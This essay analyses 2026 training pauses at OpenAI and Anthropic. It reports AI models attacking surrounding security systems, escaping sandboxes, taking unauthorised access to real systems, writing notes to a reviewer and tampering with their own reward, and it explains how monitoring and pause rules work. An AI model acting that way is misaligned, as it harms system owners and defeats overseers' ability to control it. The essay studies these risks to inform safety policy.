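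OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A limit written in advance therefore affected what the company did. But the limit was qualitative, and experts had to judge what counted as "many" systems or as a well-defended one.

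On 18 August OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while engineers strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It said it was still holding back its largest planned RL run because it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests first.

The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after that post. On 1 September OpenAI announced the restart, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

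OpenAI says it restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but its announcement gives no numerical threshold that the evidence had to meet. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines came out a month after the restart. The test results published with the announcement are for Astra, while the paused run was meant to produce future versions of the model. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the evaluation from an incident it already knew about, and a long RL run can change a model's behaviour considerably.

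The capability tests also had limits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to offer the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers at first. Reaching the Critical level had delayed the model's release and changed its terms, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient, much as the Pentagon certifies its own programmes after a cost breach.

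OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a two-week delay to all of a company's progress would set it back about half a point. The actual setback could be smaller because other work continued, or larger because progress has been speeding up and some restrictions lasted longer than two weeks.

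### The monitoring rule

During this period OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping work in progress. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

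If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers any use with tools.

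An activity could therefore continue for an hour after the system detects it. That is a slow response to a capable agent, since one of OpenAI's internal models needed about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls the pause automatic, but according to OpenAI's August post, staff decide whether to pause. Automatic pauses for unacknowledged alerts came only with the September guidelines.

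Other tools act sooner. Anthropic built a detector that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors on the released Astra can also stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT, the user may then be able to review the action, while a task running through the developer interface stops without that option.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing, a company can therefore do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, as much monitored work as before. Over a year, it would lose the equivalent of two months of that work, more than four times the length of the RL pause. This overhead applies only to running models, not to updating their parameters, but it suggests that permanent safeguards can slow a company more than a well-publicised pause.

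The 30-minute deadline is a preset number and a good rule for emergencies. But a model's behavior triggers it, so it would not stop the training of a well-behaved model whose capabilities were growing much faster than expected.

### Anthropic's decisions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to stop development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic changed this general commitment to pause in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It justified the change mainly by arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

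That same month, Anthropic rolled back a training run partway through. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of RL, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments that had produced them.

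This is the best public example of a checkpoint working as supporters of progress tracking hope. Staff found the problem before it caused an outside incident, and fixing it took only a few days. But they found it by reading what the model wrote, and loss or a capability index would probably not have revealed it.

By spring Anthropic was creating RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some runs on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

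Anthropic had argued that it would not immediately need to pause as capabilities advanced if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests, in one case because a contractor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Most RL had resumed by the announcement, with new monitoring. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

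Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat, to find out what flawed environments can do. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. This result supports pausing training on faulty environments even when the model's scores look normal.

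On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

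A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the delay on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. This is possible, since the company had a new and stronger internal model in November. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Outsiders could more easily judge whether the delay was real if Anthropic had registered its training schedule with an evaluator beforehand.

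### What triggered the pauses

| When in 2026 | What the company did | How long it lasted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rolled back an RL run | Three days of training discarded | Signs of cheating during training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to RL environments | About a month | Flawed environments and accidental training on reasoning |
| Summer | OpenAI paused RL on models meant for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
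| Summer | OpenAI held its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Need for better safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Summer | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude in tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security |

OpenAI's August post contains some evidence that measured progress mattered too. Besides the break-in and Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI cites "rapid progress in our internal research" as a reason for urgency. But it doesn't say how fast it had expected progress to be, or how large a surprise would have led to a pause. OpenAI may have compared Astra with a private forecast, but its public explanation doesn't depend on one.

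Amodei gave faster progress more weight. In his September essay, his first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but just as misaligned could take over much of the internet.

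The November delay is harder to classify. It came in the same month that Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated research, which is based on the rate of progress. Amodei didn't mention that threshold when he announced the delay, and he said no incident caused it. The rate of progress may well have influenced the decision, but Anthropic hasn't presented the delay as the result of a preset rule.

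OpenAI's executives dismissed safety concerns from staff months before its models began breaking into outside systems, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Visible harm seems to have persuaded the company after internal warnings failed to. Waiting for visible harm is a poor basis for policy, because the first visible failure of a much more capable model could be far worse.

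### The case for continuing

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead if rivals keep going. Customers may also leave for a more capable product.

Leading companies argue that losing the lead is also bad for safety. Amodei says Anthropic can persuade other companies to adopt safer practices by competing with them for staff and customers, and that this works best when it is ahead. He also objects that stopping AI development could let authoritarian states get ahead and would deprive the world of great benefits.

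A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, offers illustrative numbers for this argument. Suppose AI goes well 80% of the time if the most careful company leads, but only 60% of the time if another does. Suppose also that the careful company is sure to stay ahead unless it pauses, and that a pause would raise its own 80% to 82%. If *q* is the chance that it loses the lead by pausing, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

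0.82 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q

This is higher than 80% only if *q* is below about 9%. A modest safety gain is therefore not worth a large risk of falling behind. But if the rivals paused for just as long, *q* would be close to zero and the pause would be worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that the company is safer than its rivals. If two companies each believe this about themselves, both have a reason to race, and at least one is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that its progress pushes others to race. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

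Amodei also acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The size of this effect is one of the main uncertainties in the argument. Racing to stay ahead may help if a leader mostly improves its rivals' safety, but if it mostly speeds them up, the time lost to the race may outweigh the benefits of the leader's better practices.

Another argument for continuing is that safety researchers need strong models to study. Amodei thinks this was a good reason not to slow down in 2023, when models could barely act on their own and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now draws the opposite conclusion because current models already give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

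OpenAI also expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. This is a reason to keep using strong models, but it doesn't require training a stronger one immediately. A company could pause its next training run and use its existing models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

### Shared limits and the White House accord

If the main drawback of pausing is losing ground to rivals, companies should prefer to slow down together. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Pachocki later proposed limits on loss, which was one way to make the request concrete.

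Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought they still lacked serious preventive controls. His criticism about predictability is fair, since nobody outside either company could have predicted from a published number when its runs would stop or restart.

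On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
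- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord could support shared progress tracking, because the companies have promised to monitor models during training, let outsiders check the monitoring, and meet regularly to set safety standards. But none of the four layers specifies a capability level, a loss or a rate of progress at which training must stop. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start".

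The critic Dave Karpf doubts that self-policing can work. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering and began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay. OpenAI postponed its listing, and Altman said it would wait until the company could make "confident safety decisions".

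*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei now also wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, so even willing companies may need government involvement. A law could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but only among the companies it covers.

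### How a preset number could prove binding

To show that it will pause training because of a preset limit, a company would have to publish the limit and the condition for resuming before the run starts. The model would then have to cross the limit when no incident had occurred and the company had a commercial reason to continue. The company would have to stop, and resume only after an outside evaluator confirmed that it had met the original condition. Outsiders would learn little if no model reached the limit, or if a model reached it when a break was already planned.

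Companies can set such conditions for themselves. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous job. Most teams met them by early summer. The commitment was easier to keep because these teams were not holding up a frontier training run.

Anthropic's planned January start is a harder test. The company could publish the security and alignment results it requires before pretraining begins, and let its embedded evaluators report whether it has achieved them. If one result still fell short in January, a further delay would be good evidence that the standard was binding. Outsiders would also learn if Anthropic lowered the standard or started anyway.

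One case would not show that companies reliably pause training when they cross a threshold. Even if companies paused at five out of five independent crossings, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators would therefore need to report every crossing, including those where a company continued training.
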